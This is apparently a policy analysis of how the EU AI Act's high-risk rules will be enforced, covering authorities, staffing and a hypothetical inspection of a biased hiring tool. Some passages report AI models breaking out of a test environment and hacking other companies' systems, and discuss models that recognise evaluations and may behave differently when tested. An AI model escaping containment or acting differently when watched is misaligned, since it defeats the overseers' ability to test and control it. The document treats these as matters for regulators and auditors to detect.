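When the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it argued that internal checks by providers, followed by strong enforcement after sale, were reasonable for most Annex III systems. It reasoned that providers knew their own systems, the technology was changing quickly, and expertise in auditing AI was only beginning to develop. A recital of the final Act adds that limiting outside assessment is appropriate, at least in an initial phase, because professional certifiers have experience with product safety, whereas these systems pose different kinds of risk.

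The legal scholars Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius criticised this arrangement in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) because hardly anyone outside the company would examine a system before people were subject to it. Even for biometric systems, outside assessment would become optional once there were standards to follow. They also doubted that private standards organisations should settle questions about fundamental rights. Lawmakers later added a duty to register systems that providers had declared exempt and a right to complain to an authority, but they kept internal control for seven of the eight areas.

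The Commission was right about the shortage of certifiers. In its 2025 proposal for the amendment, it reported delays in designating the bodies that carry out conformity assessments. If the Act had required a certificate for every hiring tool and exam grader, lawmakers would probably have had to postpone the requirement repeatedly, as they did for diagnostic tests. Critics can reply that testing companies will not train AI auditors until somebody has to hire them. On that view, setting a distant but firm date for compulsory assessment would have created the missing capacity.

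Defenders of internal control can also point to the failures of paid examiners. PIP hid its industrial silicone from a notified body for years, and auditors in Gujarat reported false readings for the factories that hired them. An AI provider would likewise choose and pay its notified body. These cases are a good reason not to expect an outside examiner to catch fraud, but they are a weaker argument for internal control where companies make honest mistakes, which are likely to be common in the first years of a complicated law with few or no standards to explain it.

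The Commission's best defence of this arrangement is that it need not be permanent. Article 43 lets the Commission extend outside assessment to the other seven areas without a new law, after considering how well internal control works and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. To use this power well, the Commission needs to know how many declarations are false. Providers have no reason to publish this, so authorities would have to find out by testing a sample of systems.

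The same 2025 proposal also reported that Member States had been slow to designate the authorities meant to check systems after sale, and the amendment gave this as another reason for the new dates. A lack of notified bodies is a reason to rely on later checks only if the authorities are ready to make them. The critics therefore have a stronger case against the lack of guaranteed checks than against internal control itself. Since the diesel scandal, EU law has required each country to test a minimum number of cars, but the AI Act sets no such minimum for AI systems.

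## The authorities that will check AI systems

National market surveillance authorities will check most high-risk AI systems, as they already check chargers and toys. The Commission's AI Office will check some of the others. They have no declarations of conformity to examine yet, because the duties for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027. That gives the authorities a year to prepare, but many governments were late even in naming them.

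### Who checks which system

Every Member State must designate at least one market surveillance authority for the AI Act. In this role, the bodies that already inspect medical devices, lifts or toys normally also check the AI in those products, and financial supervisors normally check the AI systems that banks and insurers use in their financial services. For AI that police, border guards or courts use, a Member State must designate its data protection authority or another body with the same guarantees of independence.

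Since the 2026 amendment, Articles 75 and 75a have made the AI Office solely responsible for supervising some AI systems. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, explains that the Office supervises a system if its provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the general-purpose model the system is built on. General-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini models, can do many different tasks. The Office also supervises systems built into very large online platforms and search engines, a legal category that now includes ChatGPT, as Uuk (2026) notes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

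National authorities remain responsible for AI in Annex I products and for systems used by police, border authorities, courts or financial institutions, even if one company made both the model and the system.

| AI system | Who checks it |
|---|---|
| A start-up's exam-grading software, built on another company's model | National market surveillance authority |
| Exam-grading software from the company that made the model | AI Office |
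| A tool for ranking applicants, built into a very large online platform | AI Office |
| Diagnostic software in a medical device | National authority for medical devices |
| A bank's credit-scoring system | Usually the national financial supervisor |
| Face recognition for the police | Data protection authority or a similarly independent body |
| Any system an EU institution uses | European Data Protection Supervisor |

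A company that sells dozens of systems built on its own model will deal mainly with one supervisor instead of 27. But two nearly identical hiring tools can have different supervisors because of a technical choice that neither employers nor applicants can see. If a provider replaces its own model with a rival's, responsibility for supervising the tool may move from Brussels to a national authority that has never examined it.

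### Many governments missed the deadline

Governments had until 2 August 2025 to designate their authorities. A week before the deadline, most were behind schedule, according to the study *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* (2025).

A country with several authorities must also choose one as its single point of contact for the public and for other governments. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, counted eight contact points for the 27 EU countries in March 2026. The list in the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* still had eight in April, and in three of those countries (Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain) the choice was not yet final. France, Germany, the Netherlands and Poland were among the 19 countries with no contact point listed.

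Germany's law took effect on 29 July. Denmark had not named its national supervisor by 6 August, according to B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026), so Danes had no national body to complain to about rules that had applied since 2 August.

Counting Germany and three countries whose decisions were pending, at least nine had chosen a lead authority by the summer. The figure for December is probably higher, since governments have had several more months and a country can designate its authorities before the Commission lists a contact point. But the work was not finished in September, when *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) described Member States as still "actively structuring" their arrangements. The Commission can take a government to court for missing the deadline. In August it only pointed out, in *Commission starts enforcing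 AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026), that enforcement would depend on countries designating their authorities properly and giving them enough resources.

The law firm CMS's *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU* gives a much larger number, based on the authorities that governments have notified to the Commission. The two figures are compatible because a country needs only one contact point but may have a separate authority for each type of product, and sometimes for each region. Most of the 2,000 are probably existing product inspectorates, so the count does not mean that 2,000 offices have staff who know how to test AI.

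### Germany, Ireland and Spain

The governments that have named their authorities have chosen very different bodies. Italy's contact point is its cybersecurity agency, Latvia's is a consumer protection office and Luxembourg's is the data protection commission. Cyprus, Lithuania and Slovenia chose communications regulators.

Germany also chose a network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, which oversees telecommunications and energy. It handles market surveillance and is the central body for complaints about AI, according to Telecompaper's *Federal Network Agency takes central role in AI Regulation monitoring*. Before the law passed, the Bundesnetzagentur expected the authorities that check products such as machinery and medical devices to check the AI in them too. It already checks radio equipment itself. For Annex III fields such as critical infrastructure and law enforcement, however, it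 wrote that "no structures are in place". Germany therefore has experienced inspectors for AI in products but must build supervision of most self-declared systems almost from nothing. *KI-MIG*, by the testing industry association TÜV-Verband, welcomed the new law and called for market surveillance capacity to grow quickly. The association's members could win work from stricter supervision, but the Bundesnetzagentur's description also supports the call for more capacity.

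Ireland has divided the work among fifteen existing regulators, including the Workplace Relations Commission, which deals with employment disputes. *Ready, Set, Regulate* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) describes plans for a National AI Office, due by August 2026, that would coordinate the regulators and give them access to shared technical experts. An employment regulator knows what unfair recruitment looks like but probably has few people who can test a ranking algorithm. The shared experts could make up for that, but only if the regulators consult them. In New York, the consumer department failed to consult the city's technology office.

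Spain has set up a specialised agency for AI supervision. This puts the technical staff in one place, where they can use what they learn from one system to examine the next. But the agency will have to learn about schools, hospitals and recruitment, or get that knowledge from other regulators.

These structures do not show how many officials can test an AI system or how much money they have for testing. The AI Act requires each country to give its authorities enough permanent staff with a thorough understanding of AI, data, cybersecurity and fundamental rights, but sets no minimum number. A small country could name an existing regulator, add AI to the duties of two lawyers and argue that it had met the requirement.

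### How many people the AI Office has

The AI Office has published more about its staff, though the figures differ slightly. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the unit that evaluates the most advanced models at 36 people. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, had told Parliament that the office employed more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández). The difference may come from unfilled posts or from who counts as a member of the unit, but either way about 40 people are responsible for assessing models from some of the richest companies in the world.

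Most of the safety unit has a technical background, particularly in cybersecurity, so the AI Office starts with expertise that New York lacked. But it has had trouble growing. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that the office had more than 125 staff and hoped to recruit another 35 by the end of that year. That would have brought the total to about 160, noticeably more than the figure Virkkunen later gave.

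On 31 July the Commission presented an expansion of 38 people, according to McNeil (2026) in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the safety and compliance units have 71 people together and that about 40 more positions are expected during 2027. If the 38 and the 40 are largely the same posts, many of the new staff will arrive only in the year before the high-risk rules begin. They will also have much to do besides checking high-risk systems, because the AI Office alone enforces the rules for general-purpose models.

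### First requests to makers of general-purpose models

The AI Office has focused mostly on those rules so far. It gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests went to more than 30 companies, according to GRIP's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*. Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* lists cybersecurity, safety and copyright as the subjects. Providers of the most powerful models, which the Act treats as a possible source of large-scale harm, received extra questions.

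The requests show that the AI Office was ready to use its new powers within three weeks. Many national authorities took longer than that to be set up. The requests do not concern declarations of conformity, because a general-purpose model is not in itself a high-risk system and its provider does not sign an EU declaration or add a CE marking.

Security incidents also influenced the timing. In July, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that some of its Claude models had broken into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests. Stan reports that Brando Benifei, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a corporate blog post.

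Commission officials gave a different account three days later. One said that both companies had informed the Commission "bilaterally before they become public" (Foo, 2026). Both accounts could be true if the AI Office knew privately and members of Parliament found out from the blog. The Commission is better placed to know what it received, so Benifei's version is probably wrong about the Commission itself. But his underlying worry still holds, because in both versions the EU knew only what the companies chose to tell it, when they chose to tell it.

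It was also unclear whether the law covered what had happened. Uuk, summarising a New York Times investigation, notes that the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. In September OpenAI filed the first serious incident report of the new enforcement period, about the hijacking of a German wiki, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The Commission announced no enforcement action in response.

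By November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. The questions are sensible, but the Commission is again relying on the companies to answer them.

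Several civil society groups, two members of Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell object, in an open letter to EU leaders, that the most demanding duties for advanced models depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about such things as computing power and test results. The AI Office has the legal power to evaluate models itself. Repeating some of the companies' tests would give it much more experience than mostly reading their replies, and that experience would also help with high-risk systems.

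### Where people can report a problem

The AI Office has opened three reporting channels. Anyone, including consumers and campaign groups, can use the complaint tool, but only for systems that the AI Office supervises. Complainants must give their names, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool*. The whistleblower tool accepts anonymous reports from people with a professional connection to a company, such as employees. Companies that build systems on another provider's general-purpose model can complain about that provider through the third channel, described in the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026).

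For all other systems, people complain to a national authority. To know where to write, a rejected job applicant would therefore have to suspect that an AI system had treated her unfairly and then find out who made the model behind it, which few applicants could do. The AI Office can forward a misdirected complaint to the right national authority if the applicant agrees, which is better than what happened to most of the test calls in New York. But Denmark had no such authority in August, so the Office could not have forwarded a complaint there.

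Complaints may still reveal more than they did in New York, because from December 2027 employers will have to tell applicants when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them. Some employers may ignore this duty, as some did in New York.

Whistleblowers are the more promising source of information about false declarations. An employee may know that the company never ran the tests described in its file, or that it threw away the bad results, which an outsider could take months to establish. People can report violations to the European Commission in any official EU language, according to CADE's *EU Commission launches confidential whistle-blower tool for reporting AI Act violations*. But national authorities will supervise most of the start-ups that sell hiring tools and exam graders, so a tip about one of these companies is useful only if it reaches an authority with the staff to follow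 it up.

### Reasons to expect better by December 2027

Authorities that check AI systems will have some advantages over those that check ordinary goods. Their powers to access a provider's data and code will let inspectors do much of the work remotely, instead of buying a product, shipping it to a laboratory and cutting it open. Once an authority has written a good test for bias in hiring tools, it can use the test on many such tools, and authorities in other countries can copy it.

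Existing regulators' knowledge is another advantage. A medical device authority already knows the manufacturers, the typical faults and the harm those faults cause to patients, so countries that use such bodies do not have to train a new agency to recognise a dangerous infusion pump. But these regulators already struggle to check enough ordinary products, and new duties without new staff would stretch them further.

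National authorities can get scientific help from outside experts. In June the Commission appointed a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, whose subjects include evaluation methods and cross-border market surveillance, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The panel could design tests that a small authority could not develop alone, though 60 advisers cannot inspect thousands of systems. On 18 November, governments also compared their experience of market surveillance at a meeting of the AI Board, where all Member States have a seat.

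The extra time could matter most, because without the amendment the duties for Annex III systems would have begun in August 2026, when Denmark had no supervisor and Germany's had been in charge for only days. Inspectors would also have had no harmonised standards to check systems against. The first, on quality management, appeared in October, while the others were still in development, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025). An inspector can use the quality management standard to judge whether a provider has proper procedures for testing its software, but not whether the software is accurate enough.

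Governments missed the first deadline and could also waste the extra year. The Act requires them to report to the Commission every two years on their authorities' staff and money, including whether these are adequate. The next reports are due in August 2027, four months before providers of hiring and exam-grading tools must start signing declarations. A government that discovers a shortage only then will have little time to hire.

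## A worked example: a hiring tool with a false declaration

Suppose that in October 2028 an inspector at a national market surveillance authority examines a tool that ranks job applicants. The example is hypothetical because no provider has to sign a declaration for such a system before December 2027.

The tool reads a CV and a short questionnaire, gives the applicant a score from 0 to 100 and lists everyone who applied for the job in order of score. It runs on the provider's servers, and 400 employers use it through a website. The provider signed an EU declaration of conformity in March 2028. Four things are wrong:

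- The provider registered the tool as exempt from the high-risk rules, claiming that it only prepares for a recruiter's assessment. But the tool profiles people, so it cannot be exempt.
- The technical documentation contains a report of a bias examination that nobody ran.
- The documentation states that the tool agrees with experienced recruiters about whom to shortlist in 92% of cases. The true figure is 81%.
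- In July 2028 the provider replaced the model that calculates the scores, without repeating the conformity assessment. The new model is no more or less accurate but ranks many applicants differently.

A provider that claims an exemption does not normally sign a declaration. This provider signed one because a supermarket chain refused to buy the tool without it, and the provider put the declaration on its own website.

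### What the inspector can reach

What an inspector can find depends on access. With black-box access, an inspector can only send a system inputs and look at its outputs. White-box access adds the model's weights and intermediate calculations. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) also describes "outside-the-box" access, which covers code, documentation, data and the provider's test results.

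Most outside evaluations today are black-box, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) gives an external regulator as the typical black-box investigator and warns that conclusions reached this way are less certain. An EU inspector should have more access than that, because the AI Act grants powers over documentation, data and source code, but it is less clear that an inspector would get white-box access to the trained model.

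The table lists the four faults from the most visible to the least.

| Fault | Public information | Documents | Querying the tool | Data and source code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False exemption | The database entry contradicts the advertising | The provider's reasons for claiming the exemption | Scores change with personal details | Hardly needed |
| New model after the declaration | Release notes announce it | Version records, and any plan for the change | Old applications get new scores | How far the two models differ |
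| Inflated accuracy | Only the claim, if the provider advertises it | How the provider measured it | New applications give about 81% | Test applications also appear in the training data |
| Bias examination never run | Nothing | A report without raw results | Perhaps a gap between groups, but not whether anyone looked for it | The test data does not record sex or age |

### Two faults that show from outside

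The inspector begins by searching the EU database for hiring tools whose providers claim an exemption. This tool's entry gives its purpose as "organising applications", but on its website the provider promises "a reliability score for every candidate". Scoring a person's reliability automatically from personal data is profiling, so the entry and the website together nearly prove that the exemption claim is false. Comparing them should take about as long as the Cornell students spent looking for New York's missing audits, which was up to 30 minutes per employer.

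More cautious advertising would have made the false exemption harder to spot. The inspector would then have had to open an account and submit the same CV twice, once with a two-year employment gap added. A lower score for the version with the gap would show that the tool evaluates the person and doesn't just sort files.

The change of model is also public. The declaration names version 2.4, while the release notes announce version 3.0 with "a completely new ranking engine". The inspector cannot tell from the website whether the change was substantial in the legal sense. A recital of the AI Act gives a new software architecture as an example of a change that can turn a system into a new one, if the change may affect compliance. The provider replies that its documentation mentioned "periodic model improvements", and changes planned in the original assessment do not count as substantial. The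 inspector could answer that the phrase is too vague to count as planning this change, but a court might disagree.

In *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, the philosopher Ferrario (2026) discusses a similar dispute about a hospital system that decides which emergency patients to treat first. After a disease outbreak, the provider retrains the system every night for about a month and adds new fairness constraints. The provider insists it is still the same system because its accuracy is stable, but many of the doctors want a new assessment. Ferrario proposes that a system stays the same only if it keeps its function, the standards it is supposed to meet (such as fairness and robustness) and the degree to which it meets them. By that test, the hospital has a new system unless the provider had planned for the changes.

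The hiring tool would also count as a new system if its treatment of older applicants had changed, even if its accuracy had stayed the same. But taken literally, the proposal is stricter than the Act, because even a small drift in performance would create a new system. An inspector would need to tolerate some drift in software that changes every week.

The inspector can measure how much the change mattered. Employers still have the scores from June, so the inspector can run the same applications through version 3.0 and compare the results. If only 11 of the 20 best-ranked applicants for a job are still in the top 20, the provider will struggle to argue that the change was minor.

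### A report of an examination that nobody ran

The bias report is six pages long, with tables and a signature, and an inspector with a checklist would probably accept it. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) translates the Act's requirements into 66 checks. It classes 13 as tests of behaviour and the other 53 as controls, which look at documents, procedures and safeguards. The next table groups most of these checks by the article they mainly concern and adds examples for the hiring tool.

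| Requirement | Tests among the checks | How a breach could come to light | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | 1 of 9 | The risk file omits an obvious harm, such as bias against older applicants | A complete file that nobody uses |
| Data and fairness (Article 10) | 3 of 14 | The training data contains hardly anyone over 55 | Bias against groups that the data does not identify |
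| Documentation (Article 11) | 1 of 5 | Compulsory parts are missing | Invented results |
| Logs and records (Article 12) | 0 of 9 | The inspector's own queries are missing from the logs | Entries deleted before the inspection |
| Information for employers (Article 13) | 2 of 8 | The instructions give no error rates | Weaknesses that the provider knows about but leaves out |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | 0 of 7 | Recruiters cannot change the ranking | Recruiters who could overrule the tool but never do |
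| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | 5 of 7 | Results fall short of the stated figure | Failures in situations that nobody tested |

The other seven checks concern quality management and wider effects on society and the environment.

Even some of the 13 tests mainly check whether the provider has tested something. In one, the inspector verifies that the provider applied fairness measures across protected groups. An inspector who did this by reading the six-page report would mark the test as passed.

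Simple arithmetic may raise the first doubt, because people who invent figures do not always check them. Suppose the report states that the tool shortlisted 31% of 40 applicants with a disability. That is impossible, because 12 out of 40 is 30% and 13 out of 40 is 32.5%.

The inspector then asks for the evidence a real examination would have left: the job applications used, the program that compared the groups, its raw output and the name of the person who ran it. *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (2026) notes that the technical documentation has to demonstrate that the system complies, so the provider must show that the examination took place. The test data includes neither sex nor age, so nobody could have produced the tables in the report without guessing both from names and graduation dates.

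*The AI-Fraud Diamond* (2025) argues that deeper access is especially useful when auditors suspect fraud, because it can reveal shortcuts in development and gaps between what a company claims and what its system can do. But the provider may be able to run the examination after the inspector's letter arrives and backdate it. Version records make this harder, particularly if the inspector asks for everything at once with a short deadline. A tip from a whistleblower would save the inspector much of this work.

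*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) gives a mathematical model of why a provider would spend money on a convincing report and nothing on the examination. In the model, a seller makes its system only as open to scrutiny as buyers demand, because any more would cost money and make penalties more likely. It then reduces the actual harm only as far as the expected penalties make worthwhile. The supermarket chain demanded a declaration and got one, but it did not ask to see the data.

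### Testing the 92%

The accuracy claim is easier to test but less precise than it looks, because it does not specify which jobs it covers, who the recruiters were or whether the provider left out borderline applicants. As with the COVID-19 tests, a provider could reach a high figure by choosing easy cases.

According to the documentation, the provider tested version 2.4 on 1,000 applications that recruiters had already assessed. The inspector needs that version, because a test of version 3.0 shows only how accurate the tool is now. Buscemi and colleagues include version control among their checks partly so that others can reproduce earlier states of a system. If the provider has deleted the old model, the inspector may never establish whether the figure was false on the day of the declaration.

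Here the provider has kept the data. The inspector repeats the test and gets the claimed 92% again. The inspector then compares the test data with the training data and finds that 600 of the 1,000 test applications are in both. The model learned from these 600, so its good results on them are weak evidence of how it treats new applicants.

| Applications | Number | Agreement with recruiters | Cases of agreement |
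|---|---|---|---|
| Also in the training data | 600 | 99% | 594 |
| New to the model | 400 | 81% | 324 |
| All | 1,000 | 92% | 918 |

With 400 new applications, the margin of error is about four percentage points, so chance does not explain the difference between 81% and 92%. The inspector has found the inflated figure without collecting any more applications. The overlap could be an honest mistake, since large datasets easily end up with duplicates.

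Without the provider's data, the inspector would need new applications and recruiters to assess them. If two recruiters each spent ten minutes on every one of 200 applications, the work would take about 67 hours, and the margin of error would be wider, at more than five points. The provider could also argue that these recruiters were stricter than its own.

The Act does not set a minimum accuracy, and 81% may be acceptable for a hiring tool. But the provider must state the tool's accuracy in the instructions for use. If it repeated the 92% figure there, employers relied on a false number, and the inspector does not have to decide how accurate the tool should have been.

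### How many applications a bias test needs

So far the inspector knows that nobody examined the tool for bias, but not whether it is biased. Suppose employers invite everyone who scores above 70, and the inspector suspects that 30% of men and 24% of women are invited. The impact ratio would then be 0.80, exactly at the American four-fifths threshold.

A small sample could show such a gap by chance, or miss a real one. Inspectors can limit both errors by deciding on the sample size beforehand. By convention, a test at the 5% level wrongly reports a gap in one out of 20 cases where none exists, and a test with 80% power detects a real gap of the expected size four times out of five. The number of applications needed from each group is approximately

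*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two selection rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% level and 0.84 to 80% power. For 30% and 24%, this gives

*n* = 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.1824) / 0.06² ≈ 855

or 1,710 applications in all. The number depends heavily on the size of the gap.

| Selection rates | Impact ratio | Applications per group |
|---|---|---|
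| 30% and 15% | 0.50 | 118 |
| 30% and 24% | 0.80 | 855 |
| 30% and 27% | 0.90 | about 3,550 |

Very unfair tools can therefore be exposed with few applications, but detecting a gap of three points takes more than many employers receive in a year. Testing many groups raises the required number further. With ten independent comparisons at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40%. Using a 0.5% level for each comparison lowers that chance to about 5% but requires about 1,450 applications per group.

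The inspector can save effort by submitting each application twice, changing only the first name from a man's to a woman's. Suppose only the man gets through in 8% of these pairs, only the woman does in 2%, and both get the same result in the rest. The gap is again six points, but about 215 pairs are now enough to detect it because the applicants in each pair differ only in first name.

Changing the name on an application would not catch a tool that ignores names but marks down part-time work, which is more common among women. To detect that, the inspector needs realistic applications that differ in the ways men's and women's careers do. Ethnic bias is even harder to detect because many European employers do not record ethnicity.

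The test result also depends on the cut-off score. A tool may pass men and women at similar rates with a cut-off of 50 but at very different rates with a cut-off of 85, so a test at the wrong cut-off can miss a gap that affects applicants for the most sought-after jobs. The inspector should ask employers which cut-offs they use.

### A gap without a pass mark

Suppose the inspector submits 855 realistic applications from each group and measures selection rates of exactly 30% for men and 24% for women. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 1.8 to 10.2 percentage points, so the tool probably favours men. The interval for the impact ratio runs from 0.68 to 0.94, so the inspector cannot be sure that the tool falls below the four-fifths threshold, which is not EU law.

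More applications would narrow the interval but would not settle whether the tool complies, because the AI Act sets no maximum gap. It requires the provider to examine its data for bias and take appropriate measures against it. The provider could argue that more of the men had relevant experience, which may be a sound argument if the job needs that experience. But if the tool rewards uninterrupted careers for no good reason, it may amount to discrimination, which courts assess case by case under equality law.

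The missing examination is therefore a better basis for enforcement than the gap, because the provider was obliged to do the examination whether or not a six-point gap is too large. The gap helps to show why the omission matters, and may persuade a court that a small fine would be too lenient.

Harmonised standards could make the inspector's task easier, but the only one available so far, EN 18286:2026, covers the company's quality management procedures. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that the Commission announced its publication in the Official Journal on 19 October 2026. Others, including prEN 18228 on risk management, were still in preparation when Buscemi and colleagues wrote.

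By the time of this imaginary inspection, new standards may specify how to choose the groups, how many applications to test and how to report the results, which would remove many arguments. They are less likely to set one maximum gap for all systems, because a gap that is tolerable in a tool for sorting applications might be unacceptable in one that grades exams.

Whoever writes such a limit decides how much unequal treatment the law tolerates, and the public can see little of the process. In November 2026 the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to ensure it became more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Her request also matters for inspectors, because if a standard is weak, they will need strong evidence to overcome the presumption of conformity that comes with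 it.

### Answers that the provider could falsify

The tests so far assume that the tool's answers are genuine. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested how much an auditor gains from more queries, more computing capacity and more access to the model's internals. They trained 1,650 small models that each made a yes-or-no decision from five inputs, then built automated auditors to estimate how differently each model treated two groups.

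Going from 4 to 100 queries per estimate reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points, provided the auditor had enough computing capacity to use them. Seeing the model's internal calculations reduced it by only 1 to 3 points. This makes sense because a gap in selection rates is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs. To check whether the hiring tool favours men, an inspector can learn most of what they need by submitting applications.

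In another experiment, Goyal and colleagues tested whether an auditor could catch a dishonest provider. Their imaginary developer answered some queries with the model's response to a different input. An auditor that saw only the yes-or-no answers did no better than chance, however many queries it made. With access to the raw scores and all the internal layers, its average performance rose to roughly 0.7, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Deeper access was therefore necessary, but the auditor was still wrong much of the time.

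These models were tiny and were trained on artificial data, so the exact figures do not apply to a commercial hiring tool. The contrast between the two tasks probably does apply, because a falsified answer can look just like a real one.

Unlike the auditors in the experiment, however, the inspector can query the tool under a false name. If the inspector submits applications through what looks like an ordinary employer's account, the provider cannot falsify the answers without also falsifying them for its paying customers. An account that the provider sets up for the authority could instead give access to a cleaned-up version of the tool, as in the Volkswagen case.

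### Could the tool recognise a test?

*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a post by the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that some advanced AI models suspect when someone is testing them. Whether this matters for the hiring tool depends on how the provider built it.

A simple ranking model scores a CV by a fixed calculation, so the same application gets the same score in everyday use as during an official test. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) similarly distinguishes simple tools from the most advanced models. Outsiders cannot see into a simple tool, such as the statistical software that some American courts use in sentencing, mainly because its maker keeps it secret, so requiring disclosure would largely solve the problem. With the most advanced models, disclosure may not be enough.

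The question is more open if the hiring tool is built on a large language model, which might notice that 200 CVs are suspiciously alike. Noticing is harmless unless it changes the scores. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) makes this distinction about a far more capable model. If the tool also writes a reason for each score, the inspector cannot rely on a lie detector to check it. Goyal and colleagues trained detectors on one kind of lie by language models. With full access, the detectors scored 0.99 on that kind and only 0.67 on others, on the same scale as before.

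The inspector can check for a difference in behaviour without knowing whether the model has detected the test. Employers' records contain real applications with the scores they received. The inspector resubmits some of them, mixed with the artificial ones, and compares the new scores with the old. If version 3.0 gave a CV 74 in September and gives it 74 again during the inspection, the test is probably not affecting the result. A language model's scores may vary a little each time, so the inspector should submit each application several times and compare the averages.

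For a simple tool, deliberate programming by the provider is the greater risk. Checking old scores against new ones would help with that too.

### What makes this tool easier to inspect than a charger

All 400 employers use the same model on the same servers, so one good test of the model covers every customer. A test of one charger may not cover the others, because a factory can change a component halfway through production. However, employers using the hiring tool may choose their own settings, such as how much weight to give to experience, and a fair model can produce unfair rankings under some settings.

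The advantage shrinks if other companies resell the tool under their own names. Ferrario points out that the Act has no test for when two systems on sale at the same time count as the same one, at least for Annex III systems. By contrast, the rules for medical devices let a maker rely on clinical data from another device if it can show that the two are equivalent. An inspector who wants to extend a finding to a resold version could run the same 500 applications through both. Matching scores would be strong evidence that both have the fault, but the reseller could still dispute that they are legally the same system.

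Logs also help because they show which version scored each candidate and when, whereas an inspector investigating a charger that caught fire may have only the remains. The Act requires providers to keep any logs they control for at least six months, so logs from before the July change should still exist in October 2028 but may be gone by the following spring.

Queries cost very little. Test applications can be reused, unlike the virus samples in the German COVID-19 laboratories, so an inspector can send the same 1,710 to every hiring tool on the market. But a provider that has seen them can train its tool to treat those applications well, so the authority needs to withhold some and replace the rest from time to time.

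Employers can see things that neither the provider nor the inspector can. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes that a company's own staff have the deepest technical access, while users and outside researchers often see behaviour that controlled tests miss. An employer might notice that the tool never recommends anyone over 50, or that the people it ranks highest often leave within a month. It cannot easily tell when the tool rejects good applicants, because it never finds out how they would have performed. Few employers receive enough applications to detect a six-point gap on their own, but the inspector could combine records from ten or twenty employers.

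Employers may prefer not to look for faults in the tool. In Burnat and Davidson's model, customers monitor less when switching to another supplier is expensive, because finding a fault does them little good. In their worked example, the expected harm falls from 0.37 to 0.27 when switching becomes easier, and to zero when independent audits are added. Burnat and Davidson chose these numbers to illustrate the mechanism, so the figures are not predictions of how real employers behave. But an employer that has spent a year connecting the tool to its personnel system has an obvious reason not to report a problem, and it might also fear claims from the applicants it rejected.

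### How long the inspection would take

No inspections of this kind have been published, so any estimate of the effort is rough. One reference point is the investigation by METR, an independent evaluator, after OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face. Goyal and colleagues report that three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices answering seven questions agreed beforehand. That is 18 person-days, or about two and a half per question, probably not counting preparation and writing. The researchers could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report.

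A hiring tool is simpler, but the inspector has to produce evidence that would survive an appeal. The following figures are guesses based on these cases and the steps described above. They assume an inspector who knows statistics and already has a set of suitable applications.

| Task | Working days |
|---|---|
| Show that the exemption is false | 1 |
| Compare the old and new models | 3 |
| Find the overlap that inflates the accuracy | 5 |
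| Show that nobody ran the bias examination | 4 |
| Measure the gap between men and women | 3 |
| Total | 16 |

If the provider's data were unusable and recruiters had to assess 200 new applications, the total would be about 24 days. Building the first set of test applications could take weeks, though other authorities could then reuse it. The estimate also leaves out hearings, lawyers and any appeal, which could easily take longer than the technical work.

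The missing bias examination is the hardest fault to notice, though another takes longer to prove. An inspector who asks for the data can show in four days that the examination never happened, but nothing on the provider's website would prompt anyone to ask. Proving the false exemption takes one day, and an overworked inspector might then order the provider to register the tool properly and move on to the next case. The provider could correct its database entry and keep using the same invented bias report.

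## How much detection capacity would be enough

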